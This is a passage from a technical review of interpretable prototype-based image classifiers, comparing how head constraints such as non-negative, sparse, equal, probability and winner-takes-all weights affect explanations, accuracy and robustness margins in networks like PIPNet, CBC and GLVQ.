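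These ratios ignore the size of the weights, so a weight of −0.002 counts as much as one of −2. They show that the penalty fails to exclude negative weights, but not how often those weights change a prediction. The figures for attributes also concern a different kind of decision, since the network there makes a yes-or-no prediction for each of 49 attributes instead of choosing a single class.

The penalty does not address the other two reasons the most similar prototypes may not determine the class. ProtoPNet's version does not penalize a prototype's weight for its own class, and it does not stop moderate matches from adding up. Even with the penalty, Meinert and colleagues' ProtoPNets for birds still used all 2,000 prototypes. Neither paper compares the same network trained with and without the penalty, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

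### Weights that cannot be negative

PIPNet replaces the penalty with a strict rule, and its head has no constant term:

$$\text{score}_k = \sum_j \max(0, w_{kj})\, s_j .$$

Two networks from 2026 use the same head on backbones they leave unchanged. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) first learns a *codebook*, a fixed list of vectors that stand for typical patches, and uses its entries as prototypes. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* builds each prototype from several vectors, so that one prototype can cover a pair of horns or a neck and chest.

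When a class's score has no constant term and similarities are never negative, the whole score comes from matches that an explanation can show. The gazelle paper accordingly ranks its prototypes by how often each was the strongest contributor. Most of these prototypes have a weight of zero for one of the two sexes, so when one supports the predicted sex, its contribution equals its margin contribution.

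The non-negativity rule doesn't limit the size of the weights, so a prototype can have a weight of 14 as well as a weight of 1. If classes share prototypes, the rule doesn't restrict which predictions a head can make either, because adding the same number to all of a prototype's weights can remove the negative ones without changing which class scores highest. Requiring sparse weights as well makes the rule stricter. In a network for 200 species, removing a single weight of −1 this way would also add 1 to that prototype's weights for the other 199 species, which a head with few non-zero weights can't do. PIPNet requires both non-negative and sparse weights, so a prototype can't count against one particular species and leave the rest unchanged, as it effectively can under the non-negativity rule alone.

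Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the rule does not harm accuracy, since PIPNet was the most accurate of the networks they compared on all four sets of images. On birds it reached 74.0 per cent, against 70.2 for ProtoPNet and 67.3 for ProtoPool. But PIPNet also differs from these networks in its similarity function and its pretraining without labels, and either difference could make up for accuracy lost in the head.

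The gazelle classifier was right on 87.9 per cent of its 240 test photographs, and an ordinary linear classifier using the same backbone was right on 89.1 per cent, a difference of three photographs. The paper describes a gap of this size as the accuracy lost by adding up evidence from regions that people can inspect, but three photographs are too few to establish such a loss. The linear classifier also uses no prototypes, so even a real gap would not be due to the sign of the weights alone.

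Janusz and colleagues come closer to a fair test. They replaced each patch vector with its nearest codebook entry, fed the result to the backbone's original head, and compared that head with their non-negative one. With a codebook of 500 entries, the non-negative head was 1.44 percentage points more accurate. But the comparison favours the non-negative head, because it was trained with the codebook in place, while the original head was trained on the exact vectors. A clean test would train the same network with and without allowing negative weights, and none of these papers reports one.

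### Fewer prototypes per class

A sparse head gives each class only a few non-zero weights. Because fewer matches contribute to the class score, weak matches are less likely to add up and outweigh the strongest ones, unless training makes the remaining weights larger to compensate.

Suppose that training pushes each species towards a score of 60 when all its prototypes match perfectly. A species with twelve prototypes can reach 60 with weights of 5, and a species with four needs weights of 15. If every prototype matches at 0.2, the species scores 12 in both cases, so having fewer prototypes doesn't reduce the total contribution of weak matches. But a single false match of 0.9 adds 4.5 points with twelve prototypes and 13.5 with four. Sparsity therefore makes a prediction depend more on each match, including the wrong ones. This fits the errors that Saralajew and colleagues found in PIPNet,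 in which one shared head or one hooked beak had too much influence on the decision.

Janusz and colleagues measured what sparsity costs. They took a trained ProtoQuant for the 200 bird species and kept only the prototypes with the largest weights for each species:

| Version of ProtoQuant | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| All prototypes | 87.76% |
| Ten per species | 67.21% |
| Ten per species, after further training | 86.07% |

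The fall of 20.55 points means that at least a fifth of the predictions changed when the lighter prototypes were removed. An explanation showing only the ten heaviest prototypes for each species would have left out what decided those cases. Janusz and colleagues suggest that in an unadapted backbone, the information that separates the species is spread over many prototypes.

Further training recovered most of the loss, leaving a final drop of 1.7 points. The true drop could be somewhat larger, because the full network did not get the extra training. This is still the best measurement available for any of these limits, since both versions come from the same trained network. It also shows that cutting a finished network down to ten prototypes per species changes its predictions, so a designer should train the network to work with few prototypes.

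A sparse head does not guarantee that few prototypes match. In Schlinge and colleagues' bird networks, ProtoPNet and PIPNet had equally sparse heads, with 99.3 per cent of weights at zero and about 14 non-zero weights per species. But on average, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes had a similarity more than a tenth of the highest in the photograph, compared with 68 prototypes for PIPNet. A species' score in ProtoPNet could therefore still add up several weak matches. PIPNet avoids this because a higher similarity for one prototype at a patch means lower similarities for the others there.

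### The same weight for every prototype

A designer can also fix the weights instead of training them, as PixPNet does by scoring each class with a plain sum of the similarities to its own prototypes. Unequal or negative weights then can't cause the predicted class to differ from the class of the most similar prototypes. This also saves training time, because PixPNet skips the retraining of the head, which in ProtoPNet can take up to 100 extra passes through the training images.

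With equal weights, the choice of prototypes matters more, because the head can't give duplicates less weight. Carmichael and colleagues prevent exact duplicates when they replace each prototype with its nearest training patch. If two prototypes would end up the same, they give one of them the next most similar patch instead. Two slightly different photographs of the same kind of wing would still both be allowed.

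Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025), in *SIC*, apply equal weights to whole images. Their network represents each class by several *support vectors*, each computed from one training image. To choose them, it groups the class's training images into clusters and takes the image closest to the centre of each, which also helps to keep the support vectors different from one another. The score is

$$\text{score}_k = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{sim}(f, v_i^k)}{T},$$

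where $f$ is the vector of the new image, $v_i^k$ is class $k$'s $i$-th support vector, and $N$ is the number of support vectors per class. The constant $b$ and the temperature $T$ are the same for every class, so neither affects which class scores highest.

The biases do affect the probabilities. SIC treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it can identify several objects in one picture. Its similarities are never negative, so without a negative $b$ every class would have a probability of at least 50 per cent. SIC can also give every class a low probability when an image resembles none of its support images. Wolf and colleagues criticize an earlier design that forces the probabilities of all support images to sum to one, because some image will then look like a good match whatever the input is.

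SIC still lets moderate matches outweigh a close one, but its similarity function limits how far this can go. The similarity is the length of $f$ multiplied by a power of the cosine, $\cos^B\theta$, and the length is the same in all comparisons for one image. Suppose the closest support vector has a cosine of $c$ and no support vector of another class has a cosine above $rc$, where $r$ is a number less than 1. The closest one's class is then certain to win if

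$$N r^B < 1 .$$

With three support vectors per class and $B = 2$, the most similar one guarantees that its class wins only if every rival's cosine is below 58 per cent of the highest. With $B = 10$, the limit rises to 90 per cent. Equal weights therefore work best with a steep similarity function, which favours close matches when the head no longer can.

It is hard to tell how equal weights affect accuracy. PixPNet's best version classified 81.8 per cent of uncropped bird photographs correctly, while Carmichael and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 80.2 per cent on cropped ones. The two networks have different backbones and similarity functions, so the figures show only that a network with equal weights can be competitive. Wolf and colleagues also report competitive accuracy for SIC as a whole, on tasks that include dog breeds and chest X-rays.

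Anyone who trains a ProtoPNet could, with little extra work, measure how much the learned weights add by comparing its accuracy immediately before and after the head is retrained. Before retraining, ProtoPNet predicts the class with the largest total similarity, just as an equal-weight head does. The backbone and prototypes stay the same during retraining.

### Averages

Pach, Rymarczyk and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, wanted to make prototypes less ambiguous. When a network says that two birds look alike, a person often can't tell whether it means their colour or their shape. LucidPPN handles colour separately from other visual features, so an explanation can say, for example, that two species differ mainly in the colour of the belly. Its head takes an average:

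$$\text{score}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \in P_k} s_j ,$$

with $N$ prototypes per class and similarities between 0 and 1.

Saralajew and colleagues give this average as an example of an appropriate constraint on the head. They object that nobody can tell what a high score or a high weight means in an unconstrained head. Averaging solves both problems. Every weight is $1/N$, so none can inflate a weak match, and every class's score lies between 0 and 1. For any class, a score of 0.7 means that its prototypes match at 0.7 on average. In PIPNet, by contrast, the same score can come from a good match for one jay and a poor match for another.

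Saralajew and colleagues mention averaging when they explain why the most similar prototypes need not define the class, but averaging does not solve that problem. It makes the scores comparable, yet the closest prototype still need not decide the class, because averaging dilutes a single strong match.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the prototypes stand for. Pach and colleagues designed LucidPPN's prototypes to correspond to meaningful parts of the object. If every species has one prototype for the head, one for the wing and so on, an average compares the species part by part, and a species that matches the image only at the head should lose. The gazelle classifier uses an average within each prototype for a similar purpose. It divides by the full number of vectors even when some have no match, so that a prototype can't score highly by matching only its easiest part. In both cases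 the accurate explanation is that the parts match well overall, and pointing only to the closest prototype would misdescribe the decision.

Averaging does not seem to have a consistent effect on accuracy, although no one appears to have isolated its effect. In results listed by Janusz and colleagues, LucidPPN was less accurate than PIPNet with the same type of backbone by 2.8 points on birds and 1.4 on dogs, but more accurate by 3.4 points on cars and 3.2 on flowers. LucidPPN also treats colour separately, which could explain differences in either direction. When all classes have the same number of prototypes, an average and a plain sum choose the same class, so the before-and-after test on ProtoPNet would measure how much accuracy is lost with either.

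### Which routes each limit closes

The table assumes that similarities are never negative, as in the equal-weight networks above. Of the heads compared here, only the equal-weight head rules out both unequal and negative weights, because its weights are not learned. Under all of these limits, several moderate matches can still together outscore the closest one.

| Limit on the head | Unequal weights | Many weak matches | Negative weights | Measured cost in accuracy |
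|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on weights for other classes | Open | Open | Discouraged, but they survive | Not isolated |
| Non-negative weights, no constant | Open | Open | Closed, but shared prototypes can have the same effect through positive weights | Not isolated |
| Few non-zero weights per class | Open, and each weight matters more | Fewer matches, but larger weights can cancel the benefit | Open unless the head also bans them | 1.7 points for ProtoQuant after further training, 20.6 without it |
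| Equal weights, summed | Closed | Open, especially for classes with more prototypes | Closed | Not isolated |
| Equal weights, averaged | Closed | Open, and a strong match loses force as prototypes are added | Closed | Not isolated |

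## Weights that are probabilities, and evidence from absent features

Averaging puts all classes on one scale by giving every prototype the same weight. A head can also learn unequal weights and keep the common scale, as long as each class's weights are non-negative and add up to one. Saralajew and colleagues build their network on this rule to prevent large weights from exaggerating weak matches, as they do in heads like PIPNet's. They also let a class gain support from features the input lacks.

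### A class score that is a weighted mean

With probability weights, the score of class $c$ is

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k v_{ck}\, s_k , \qquad v_{ck} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k v_{ck} = 1 .$$

This is a weighted mean of the similarities, so it can't exceed the highest similarity among the components that the class uses. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, so do the scores, and a class can reach 0.8 only if at least one of its components matches at 0.8 or better. The weights are also easier to interpret, because a weight of 0.2 is a fifth of the class's total weight, whereas a PIPNet weight of 14 has no such meaning.

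Reversals are still possible:

| Component | Similarity | Weight for A | Weight for B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| *Score* | | | | *0.42* | *0.50* |

The closest component counts only for class A, but B wins because A's other component matches poorly and has most of A's weight.

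The rule does limit how weak a winning match can be. Suppose the closest component has similarity $s^*$ and weight $v^*$ for class A, and class B doesn't use it. A scores at least $v^* s^*$, and B scores at most $s_B$, the highest similarity among its own components. So A is certain to win if

$$v^* s^* > s_B .$$

In the table $v^*s^*$ is 0.36, so B could not have won with a best match below that. But if A spread its weight over twenty components and gave the closest one 0.05, B could win with a best match just over 0.045. With unlimited weights, any match above zero can win.

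### Counting what is missing

*Classification-by-Components* (Saralajew, Holdijk et al., 2019) introduced a network, CBC, that draws on the psychologist Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise an object by breaking it down into generic parts. CBC's components do not belong to any single class, and each can support a class by being present or by being absent. For example, the presence of a vertical bar and the absence of any curve are both evidence for the digit 1.

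In the revised version that Saralajew and colleagues later proposed, the score of class $c$ for an input $x$ is

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k \big[\, r_{ck}\, d_k(x) + (1-r_{ck})(1-d_k(x)) \,\big]\, b_{ck} .$$

Here $d_k(x)$ is the similarity of component $k$, treated as the probability that the component is in the picture. The number $r_{ck}$ is the probability that an object of class $c$ should have the component, so $1-r_{ck}$ is the probability that the object should lack it. The weight $b_{ck}$ sets how much the component matters to the class, and each class's weights sum to one.

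The formula gives the class score as the probability that a random check succeeds. The check picks component $k$ with probability $b_{ck}$. For class $c$, that component should be present with probability $r_{ck}$ and absent otherwise, and it is detected in the image with probability $d_k(x)$. The check succeeds if the component should be present and is detected, which has probability $r_{ck}d_k(x)$, or if it should be absent and is not detected, which has probability $(1-r_{ck})(1-d_k(x))$.

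If $r$ is 1 for every component, the formula reduces to the weighted mean above. If $r$ is 0, a component contributes $b(1-d)$, which is largest when the picture doesn't resemble it at all. If $r$ is 0.5, it contributes $b/2$ regardless of the picture. The score is exactly 1 only if every component with nonzero weight is definitely present or definitely absent, whichever the class requires.

During training, the network learns two numbers per component for each class, one for presence and one for absence, rather than learning $r$ and $b$ separately. A softmax turns the whole list into probabilities. CBC's head therefore still uses probability weights, applied to the similarities $d_k$ and their complements $1-d_k$.

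### Absence compared with a negative weight

A little algebra puts the score in another form:

$$p_c(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_k b_{ck}\,(2r_{ck}-1)\,\big(d_k(x)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big) .$$

A component that should be missing has a negative multiplier in CBC, much as in ProtoPNet, but CBC measures its similarity from one half instead of from zero. In ProtoPNet's head, a component with a weight of −0.1 contributes nothing if the picture lacks it and subtracts 0.1 if the picture matches it perfectly. In CBC, with $b = 0.1$ and $r = 0$, the same component adds 0.1 when it is missing and nothing when it is present. The difference between present and absent is 0.1 in both heads, but only in CBC does the absence add to the class's score.

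That credit affects predictions because classes rely on absence to different degrees. If an input resembles none of the components, a weighted sum without a constant term gives every class a score of zero. CBC instead gives each class the total weight it places on absence, which could be 0.8 for one class and 0.1 for another. Saralajew and colleagues explain that RBF-type networks are good at flagging unfamiliar inputs because an input far from every centre gets nearly equal scores. This explanation does not apply to a head that counts absence, although the 2019 paper mentions promising first results with CBC on detecting outliers.

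Saralajew and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for counting absent features as evidence. Suppose two bird species share four features, and species A also has a crest. If only present features count and their probabilities are equal, each feature has a weight of 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B. A hidden wing then lowers B's score more than A's, which they consider unbalanced. Worse, a perfect photograph of species A also shows all of B's features, so both species score 1. If the lack of a crest counts as a fifth piece of evidence for B, all of B's weights become 0.2. A perfect photograph of either species then gives the right species a score of 1 and the other 0.8.

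The argument holds for equal weights, but a network can avoid the problem without counting absence. Suppose B puts 0.1 of its weight on a component that never matches anything and divides the other 0.9 equally among the four shared features. A then wins by 1 to 0.9 on a perfect photograph of A, and B wins by 0.9 to 0.8 on a perfect photograph of B. However, B can no longer score 1 even on an ideal picture, so its scores lose part of their meaning, and the leads are only half as large.

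### The 2019 version and its loose scale

The original CBC gave each component three probabilities for each class: $r^+$ that it should be present, $r^-$ that it should be absent, and $r^0$ that it doesn't matter. The three add up to one for each component, and the class score is

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\sum_k \big[ r^+_{ck} d_k(x) + r^-_{ck}(1-d_k(x)) \big]}{\sum_k \big( r^+_{ck}+r^-_{ck} \big)} .$$

Multiplying all of a class's $r^+$ and $r^-$ by the same number doesn't change its score, because the top and bottom of the fraction change by the same factor. Suppose one component has $r^+ = 0.8$ and similarity 0.9, and another has $r^- = 0.6$ and similarity 0.2, with the remaining probability in $r^0$. The score is $(0.72+0.48)/1.4$, or about 0.86. Dividing 0.8 and 0.6 by a hundred still gives 0.86, although $r^0$, the probability that a component is irrelevant, is now above 0.99 for both. Someone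 who read these probabilities as an explanation would see a confident prediction based on almost no evidence.

The revision replaces $r^0$ with the weights $b_{ck}$. A class's weights must add up to one, so they can't all shrink together, and a component that doesn't matter gets a weight near zero.

This changes how the network stores its weights but not which predictions it can make. After the division, the 2019 weights also add up to one across presence and absence, and every set of revised weights has an equivalent in the old form. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from easier training. Saralajew and colleagues found the old version hard to train on the pixels of handwritten digits. One network learned several identical components for the digit 0 and none for 4, 5, 8 or 9, and it chose among those four almost at random. The 2019 version had reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on the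 same digits with a small deep network in front, so the flaw doesn't always prevent good predictions.

### Birds, cars and pets

To test the revised head, Saralajew and colleagues attached it to PIPNet's backbone and kept PIPNet's similarities. They trained it with a *margin loss*,

$$\max\big\{0,\; \gamma + \max_{c'\neq y} p_{c'}(x) - p_y(x)\big\} ,$$

which falls to zero once the correct class $y$ leads every rival by $\gamma$, here 0.025. They also trained a PIPNet with probability weights but no evidence from absence. Each figure is the average accuracy of five networks, in per cent:

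| Network | Backbone | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPNet | ConvNeXt-tiny | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| CBC | ConvNeXt-tiny | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Probability weights alone | ConvNeXt-tiny | 28.6 | 25.3 | 69.5 |
| PIPNet | ResNet50 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| CBC | ResNet50 | 83.3 | 92.7 | 90.1 |

CBC is more accurate than PIPNet in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 6.2 points. With the ConvNeXt backbone, it also beats the published or retrained versions of ProtoPool and ProtoViT on all three collections. So a network whose head has interpretable weights need not be less accurate than other prototype networks.

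The table only weakly supports Saralajew and colleagues' claim that the gain comes from evidence from absence. They base the claim on the collapse in accuracy without such evidence, but PIPNet doesn't count absence either, and it classifies 84.3 per cent of the birds correctly. Unlike PIPNet, the network whose accuracy collapsed has weights that must add up to one, so the lack of evidence from absence can't by itself explain a fall of more than 55 points.

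Probability weights don't rule out PIPNet's predictions either. Suppose we divide every weight in PIPNet's trained head by the largest total weight of any class. The weights of that class then add up to one, and those of the other classes add up to less. We can assign each remainder to a component that never matches, as with the crested birds. Every score has been divided by the same number, so the predictions don't change. As long as PIPNet has a component that hardly ever matches, there is a head with only probability weights that is almost exactly as accurate as PIPNet, and the training failed to find it or anything close.

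One possible reason is the training loss. The paper describes the collapsed network as "another PIPNet" with a softmax on its weights and doesn't name its loss. If the network kept PIPNet's loss, its training signal was weak. That loss gives a class with score $S$ a probability proportional to $S^2+1$, and PIPNet reaches high probabilities by letting scores grow to about 60. When the weights are probabilities, no score can exceed 1. Even if the correct species scores 1 and the other 199 score 0, its probability is only $2/201$, or about 1 per cent. The loss can fall only from 5.30, for a network that has learned nothing, to 4.61, for a perfect one. With 37 breeds of pet, the highest possible probability is about 5 per cent. Accuracy fell least on pets, though having fewer classes also makes that task easier. If the paper used its margin loss instead, this explanation fails.

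The ResNet50 results are further evidence that networks can do well without relying much on evidence from absent features. According to Saralajew and colleagues, CBC rarely uses such evidence with that backbone, and they say this often makes its predictions less reliable. CBC still beats PIPNet on cars by 6.2 points, the largest gain in the table. They don't report how often CBC uses evidence from absence, and a few absent components could matter a lot in close cases. The comparisons also replaced PIPNet's loss with the margin loss, which may account for much of the improvement.

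### Handwritten digits without a backbone

The clearest evidence on this comes from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Here Saralajew and colleagues used no backbone. The networks compare the raw pixels with 20 components, using Gaussian similarities. In one set of runs each component learned its own width, and in another all the components shared one:

| Head | Training loss | Own widths | Shared width |
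|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained RBF network | Cross-entropy | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| CBC, 2019 version | Margin | 81.8 | 80.1 |
| CBC, revised | Margin | 87.4 | 86.6 |
| Probability weights alone | Cross-entropy | 77.3 | 74.1 |
| CBC, revised | Robustness | 87.8 | 92.5 |
| Probability weights alone | Robustness | 85.8 | 91.7 |

The main text of the paper compares three networks, with accuracies of 92.2, 87.4 and 77.3 per cent. It concludes that interpretable weights reduce accuracy and that evidence from absent features recovers ten points of the lost accuracy. But CBC was trained with the margin loss, and the other two networks with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. CBC also had two sets of weights per digit and used whichever gave the higher score, so that it could learn, for example, two ways of writing a 7.

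The last two rows compare the heads under the same loss, which Saralajew and colleagues designed to make predictions robust to small changes in the pixels. With a shared width, switching to this loss raises the accuracy of probability weights alone from 74.1 to 91.7 per cent, 0.2 points below the unconstrained network. CBC is more accurate than probability weights alone by 0.8 points with a shared width and by 2.0 with separate widths. In the shared-width runs, the loss also put more emphasis on misclassified digits. With less emphasis, probability weights alone reached 87.9 per cent and CBC 87.2. Under equal conditions, evidence from absence changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.0 points.

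The formula of the robustness loss suggests why it helps so much. For probability weights alone, its main term is proportional to

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}_y}{\text{score}_{c'}} ,$$

where $c'$ is the strongest rival. Only the ratio of the scores matters, so 0.2 against 0.1 counts as much as 0.8 against 0.4. Cross-entropy with the usual softmax depends on differences, and differences between scores below 1 are small. If the correct digit scores 0.2 and the other nine score 0.1, the softmax gives the correct one a probability of 10.9 per cent, hardly better than chance. Even a perfect 1 against nine zeros gives it only 23 per cent.

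For digits, difficulty in training thus explains most of the apparent need for evidence from absent features. The same is probably true of the bird photographs, but nobody seems to have checked. One test would be to train the presence-only head on them with a loss based on ratios. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant before the softmax would also work, since it leaves their order unchanged. If accuracy stayed near 30 per cent, the case for evidence from absence would be much stronger.

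### What the closest component explains in CBC

Saralajew and colleagues argue that CBC solves the interpretability problem of earlier heads because every weight is the probability of a defined event. This makes clear what each weight means, but the closest component still need not decide the class. Evidence from absent features can make a list of close matches even less informative.

Suppose a class has one component that should be present, with $b = 0.2$ and a similarity of 0.9, and eight that should be absent, each with $b = 0.1$ and a similarity of 0.05:

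$$p = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 8 \times 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.18 + 0.76 = 0.94 .$$

About four fifths of the score comes from components that the picture doesn't resemble. A rival class with all its weight on one component, whose similarity is 0.93, has the closest match but still loses. The first class could even win without a close match. If the similarity of its one required component fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its score would be 0.78, enough to beat a rival whose only component matches at 0.75.

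Absent components can contribute a large share of the score without deciding the prediction. Suppose a second rival requires the absence of the same eight components, with the same weights, and the presence of a different one that matches at 0.3. It scores $0.06 + 0.76 = 0.82$. The 0.76 cancels out in the margin contributions, so the whole lead of 0.12 comes from the two components that should be present.

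The 2019 network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, relied heavily on the absence of components. It had 5,000 components. For an average class, about five had a probability above 0.75 of being required, and 2,782 had a probability above 0.75 of having to be absent. Training produced this imbalance, since no component started with a probability of absence above 0.25. Saralajew and colleagues illustrate what the network learned about dalmatians, pandas and trolleybuses by showing the ten components most strongly required for each class. In an average class, ten such components can account for at most half a per cent of the total weight. They may still determine whether the network predicts a dalmatian or an English setter if both classes exclude the same few thousand components. The researchers suspect that the network uses absence to sort images into rough categories and presence to make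 finer distinctions.

Absent features can explain a prediction well when they are few and easy to name. In the revised network for digits, one set of weights for the digit 7 responds to a corner at the upper right and to the absence of two round shapes, which helps to tell a 7 from a 9. The other set responds to the bar that many Europeans draw through the stem. A 2019 network had nine components for ten digits, with none for the digit 1, and it recognised a 1 mostly by its lack of resemblance to an 8. Naming the closest component would explain that prediction poorly, since the image did not resemble the component that mattered most.

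Counting absence as evidence also lets one component raise one class's score while lowering another's. Another of the 2019 networks distinguished a 4 from a 9 partly by a stroke across the top, which supported 9 when present and 4 when absent. An automated attack that looked for small changes that would fool the network added a few faint pixels where that stroke would be. This lowered the score for 4 and raised the score for 9.

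The explanations are harder to trust with photographs. Saralajew and colleagues show that CBC sensibly uses the absence of a cardinal's broad beak as evidence for a vermilion flycatcher. But it also uses the absence of water in the background as evidence for a cardinal, which isn't a feature of the bird and may only reflect where people photograph cardinals. For a fish crow, CBC correctly predicts a crow, treating smooth throat feathers as evidence for the crow and their absence as evidence for the raven. However, the largest contribution to either species comes from a component that supports the raven and that the researchers could not interpret. They note that the limit on the total weight and the number of other components keep it from deciding the prediction.

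The small margin used in training makes such components matter more. Once the correct class leads by 0.025, the loss is zero, and widening the gap can't reduce it further. One component with a weight of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.3 contributes 0.03, so a meaningless match of moderate strength could reverse a correct prediction even without a large weight.

Saralajew and colleagues call their deep network only partially interpretable because the backbone that computes the similarities remains a black box. They can't explain why one component has more weight than another. They also often can't tell whether the network used the bird or the background when a patch covers both. They say the field lacks quantitative ways to assess how people interpret the components. Training can be sensitive to the starting values and the pretraining of the backbone.

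Later work has cited CBC more often than tested it. Benjamin Paassen, in an abstract in *MiWoCI Workshop* (collected by Schleif, Franke and colleagues, 2026), credits the 2019 version with making prototypes more flexible by treating them as combinations of concepts. He also argues that the final proof of interpretability is whether people can predict and use what a model does. No study appears to have tested this for CBC. *ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi et al., 2025) offers explanations of the form "this differs from that" alongside the usual ones, but it combines prototypes non-linearly and doesn't build on CBC's probabilities.

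No one has reported how often CBC predicts a class that its closest component does not support. The researchers have released their trained models, so this would be easy to count. Unlike PIPNet's weights, CBC's $r$ directly encodes whether a component should be present or absent for a given class, so one could count the photographs whose closest component should be absent for the predicted class.

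## Heads in which only the closest prototype counts

The older winner-takes-all rule predicts the label of the closest prototype, so reversals are impossible. Several recent classifiers use this rule or something close to it. Their loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to about twelve percentage points, depending largely on what the prototypes represent.

### The rule and its margin

Sato and Yamada introduced generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) in 1995. It predicts as LVQ does, by giving an input the class of its closest prototype, but it learns differently. For a training example, let $d^+$ be the distance to the closest prototype of the right class and $d^-$ the distance to the closest prototype of any wrong class. The loss for that example is

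$$g\!\left(\frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}\right),$$

where $g$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The fraction is negative exactly when the prediction is correct. Each training step pulls the closest right-class prototype towards the example and pushes the closest wrong-class prototype away, as *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization for Classification in Randomized Neural Networks* (2021) describes. LVQ1 moves only the winner.

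Half the difference between the two distances is the *hypothesis margin*:

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d^- - d^+) .$$

If $d^+ = 2$ and $d^- = 3$, the margin is 0.5. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) prove that changing the input by less than the margin cannot alter a correct prediction if the distance obeys the triangle inequality. Moving the input by $r$ takes it at most $r$ farther from a prototype of the correct class and at most $r$ closer to one of another class. The gap of 1 between the two distances shrinks by at most $2r$, so it can't close before $r$ reaches 0.5.

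The same argument works if the prototypes move instead of the input, which explains the name "hypothesis margin". *A review of learning vector quantization classifiers* (2015) distinguishes this margin, which measures how far the classifier can move, from the sample margin, which measures how far the data can move.

The margin $m$ is a cautious estimate of the input's distance from the decision boundary. With Euclidean distance and two prototypes a distance $D$ apart, the exact distance is $m\,(d^+ + d^-)/D$. In the example, $D = 4$ would give 0.625 instead of 0.5. The two values agree only when the input lies on the line segment between the prototypes.

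When only the closest prototype counts, its label determines the predicted class, barring ties, so an explanation needs only that prototype. By comparison, Soria and colleagues needed hundreds of prototypes on average to guarantee ProtoPNet's bird predictions. Explaining why the network rejected a particular rival class takes one more prototype, the closest one from that class. Such an explanation fully accounts for the final classification step, but not for why the backbone placed the input near the closest prototype.

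Saralajew and colleagues show that CBC turns into GLVQ when each class puts all its weight on the presence of a single component. The class score is then that component's similarity, $\exp(-d/\sigma)$, so the class with the most similar component wins. If all components share one width $\sigma$, the logarithm of the ratio between the right class's score and its strongest rival's is

$$\frac{d^- - d^+}{\sigma} = \frac{2m}{\sigma},$$

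and training CBC for robustness enlarges GLVQ's margin.

### Two prototypes per digit

In their MNIST experiment on raw pixels, Saralajew and colleagues also tested GLVQ, with two prototypes for each digit. They attacked both GLVQ and the unconstrained RBF network with small changes to the images, chosen to cause errors. A change of size 1.0 can turn one black pixel white or shift all 784 pixels by about 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are percentages of test images:

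| | No attack | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 | Size 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF network, correct under attack | 92.2 | 82.0 | 61.9 | 29.9 |
| GLVQ, correct under attack | 80.5 | 71.2 | 59.6 | 44.6 |
| GLVQ, certified | | 57.0 | 32.3 | 14.0 |

An image is certified if GLVQ classifies it correctly with a margin at least as large as the attack, so no attack of that size can succeed on it. Saralajew and colleagues could not compute such a guarantee for the RBF network.

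GLVQ is 11.7 points less accurate on clean images and 2.3 points less accurate at size 1.0, but 14.7 points more accurate at size 1.58. Limiting the weights does not fully explain the clean-image deficit, because a head with probability weights reached 91.7 per cent with the same number of components when trained for robustness.

A better distance recovers much of the lost accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues also replaced each prototype with a flat 12-dimensional surface, so that a single prototype can cover many variations of a digit, and measured each input's distance to the nearest point on that surface. GLVQ then reached 94.1 per cent, compared with 97.8 per cent for an RBF network with the same distance, and its certified accuracy at size 1.0 rose to 63.7 per cent. Voráček and Hein's nearest-prototype classifier reached 97.3 per cent on MNIST with ordinary Euclidean distance, so the closest-prototype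 rule allows far higher accuracy than 80.5 per cent.

### The same rule behind a deep network

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tested the rule on learned features. They trained a small network with an ordinary linear layer, froze it, and then fitted two other heads to the same features. One was GLVQ with a single prototype per class, and the other was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that maximizes the margin between classes. All three image collections have ten classes, and the figures are percentages:

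| Head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.2 |
| SVM | 98.3 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| GLVQ | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |

GLVQ is never more than two points behind the best head. There is a simple reason for this. Squaring the distance from a feature vector $z$ to a prototype $p_k$ gives

$$\lVert z - p_k\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,z\cdot p_k + \lVert p_k\rVert^2 .$$

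The first term is the same for every class, so the closest prototype is the one with the largest $z\cdot p_k - \tfrac12\lVert p_k\rVert^2$. A linear layer with a constant term for each class can compute these scores, so winner-takes-all with one prototype per class is a linear classifier.

Conversely, a linear layer can usually be rewritten as a nearest-prototype rule. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no prediction, and with ten classes and at least nine features, some such vector almost always puts the layer in that form. The resulting "prototypes" could lie far from any real image. The rule guarantees that the closest prototype decides the class, but something else has to make the prototypes meaningful. Khan and colleagues start each prototype as a training image and adjust its pixels, so people can always look at it.

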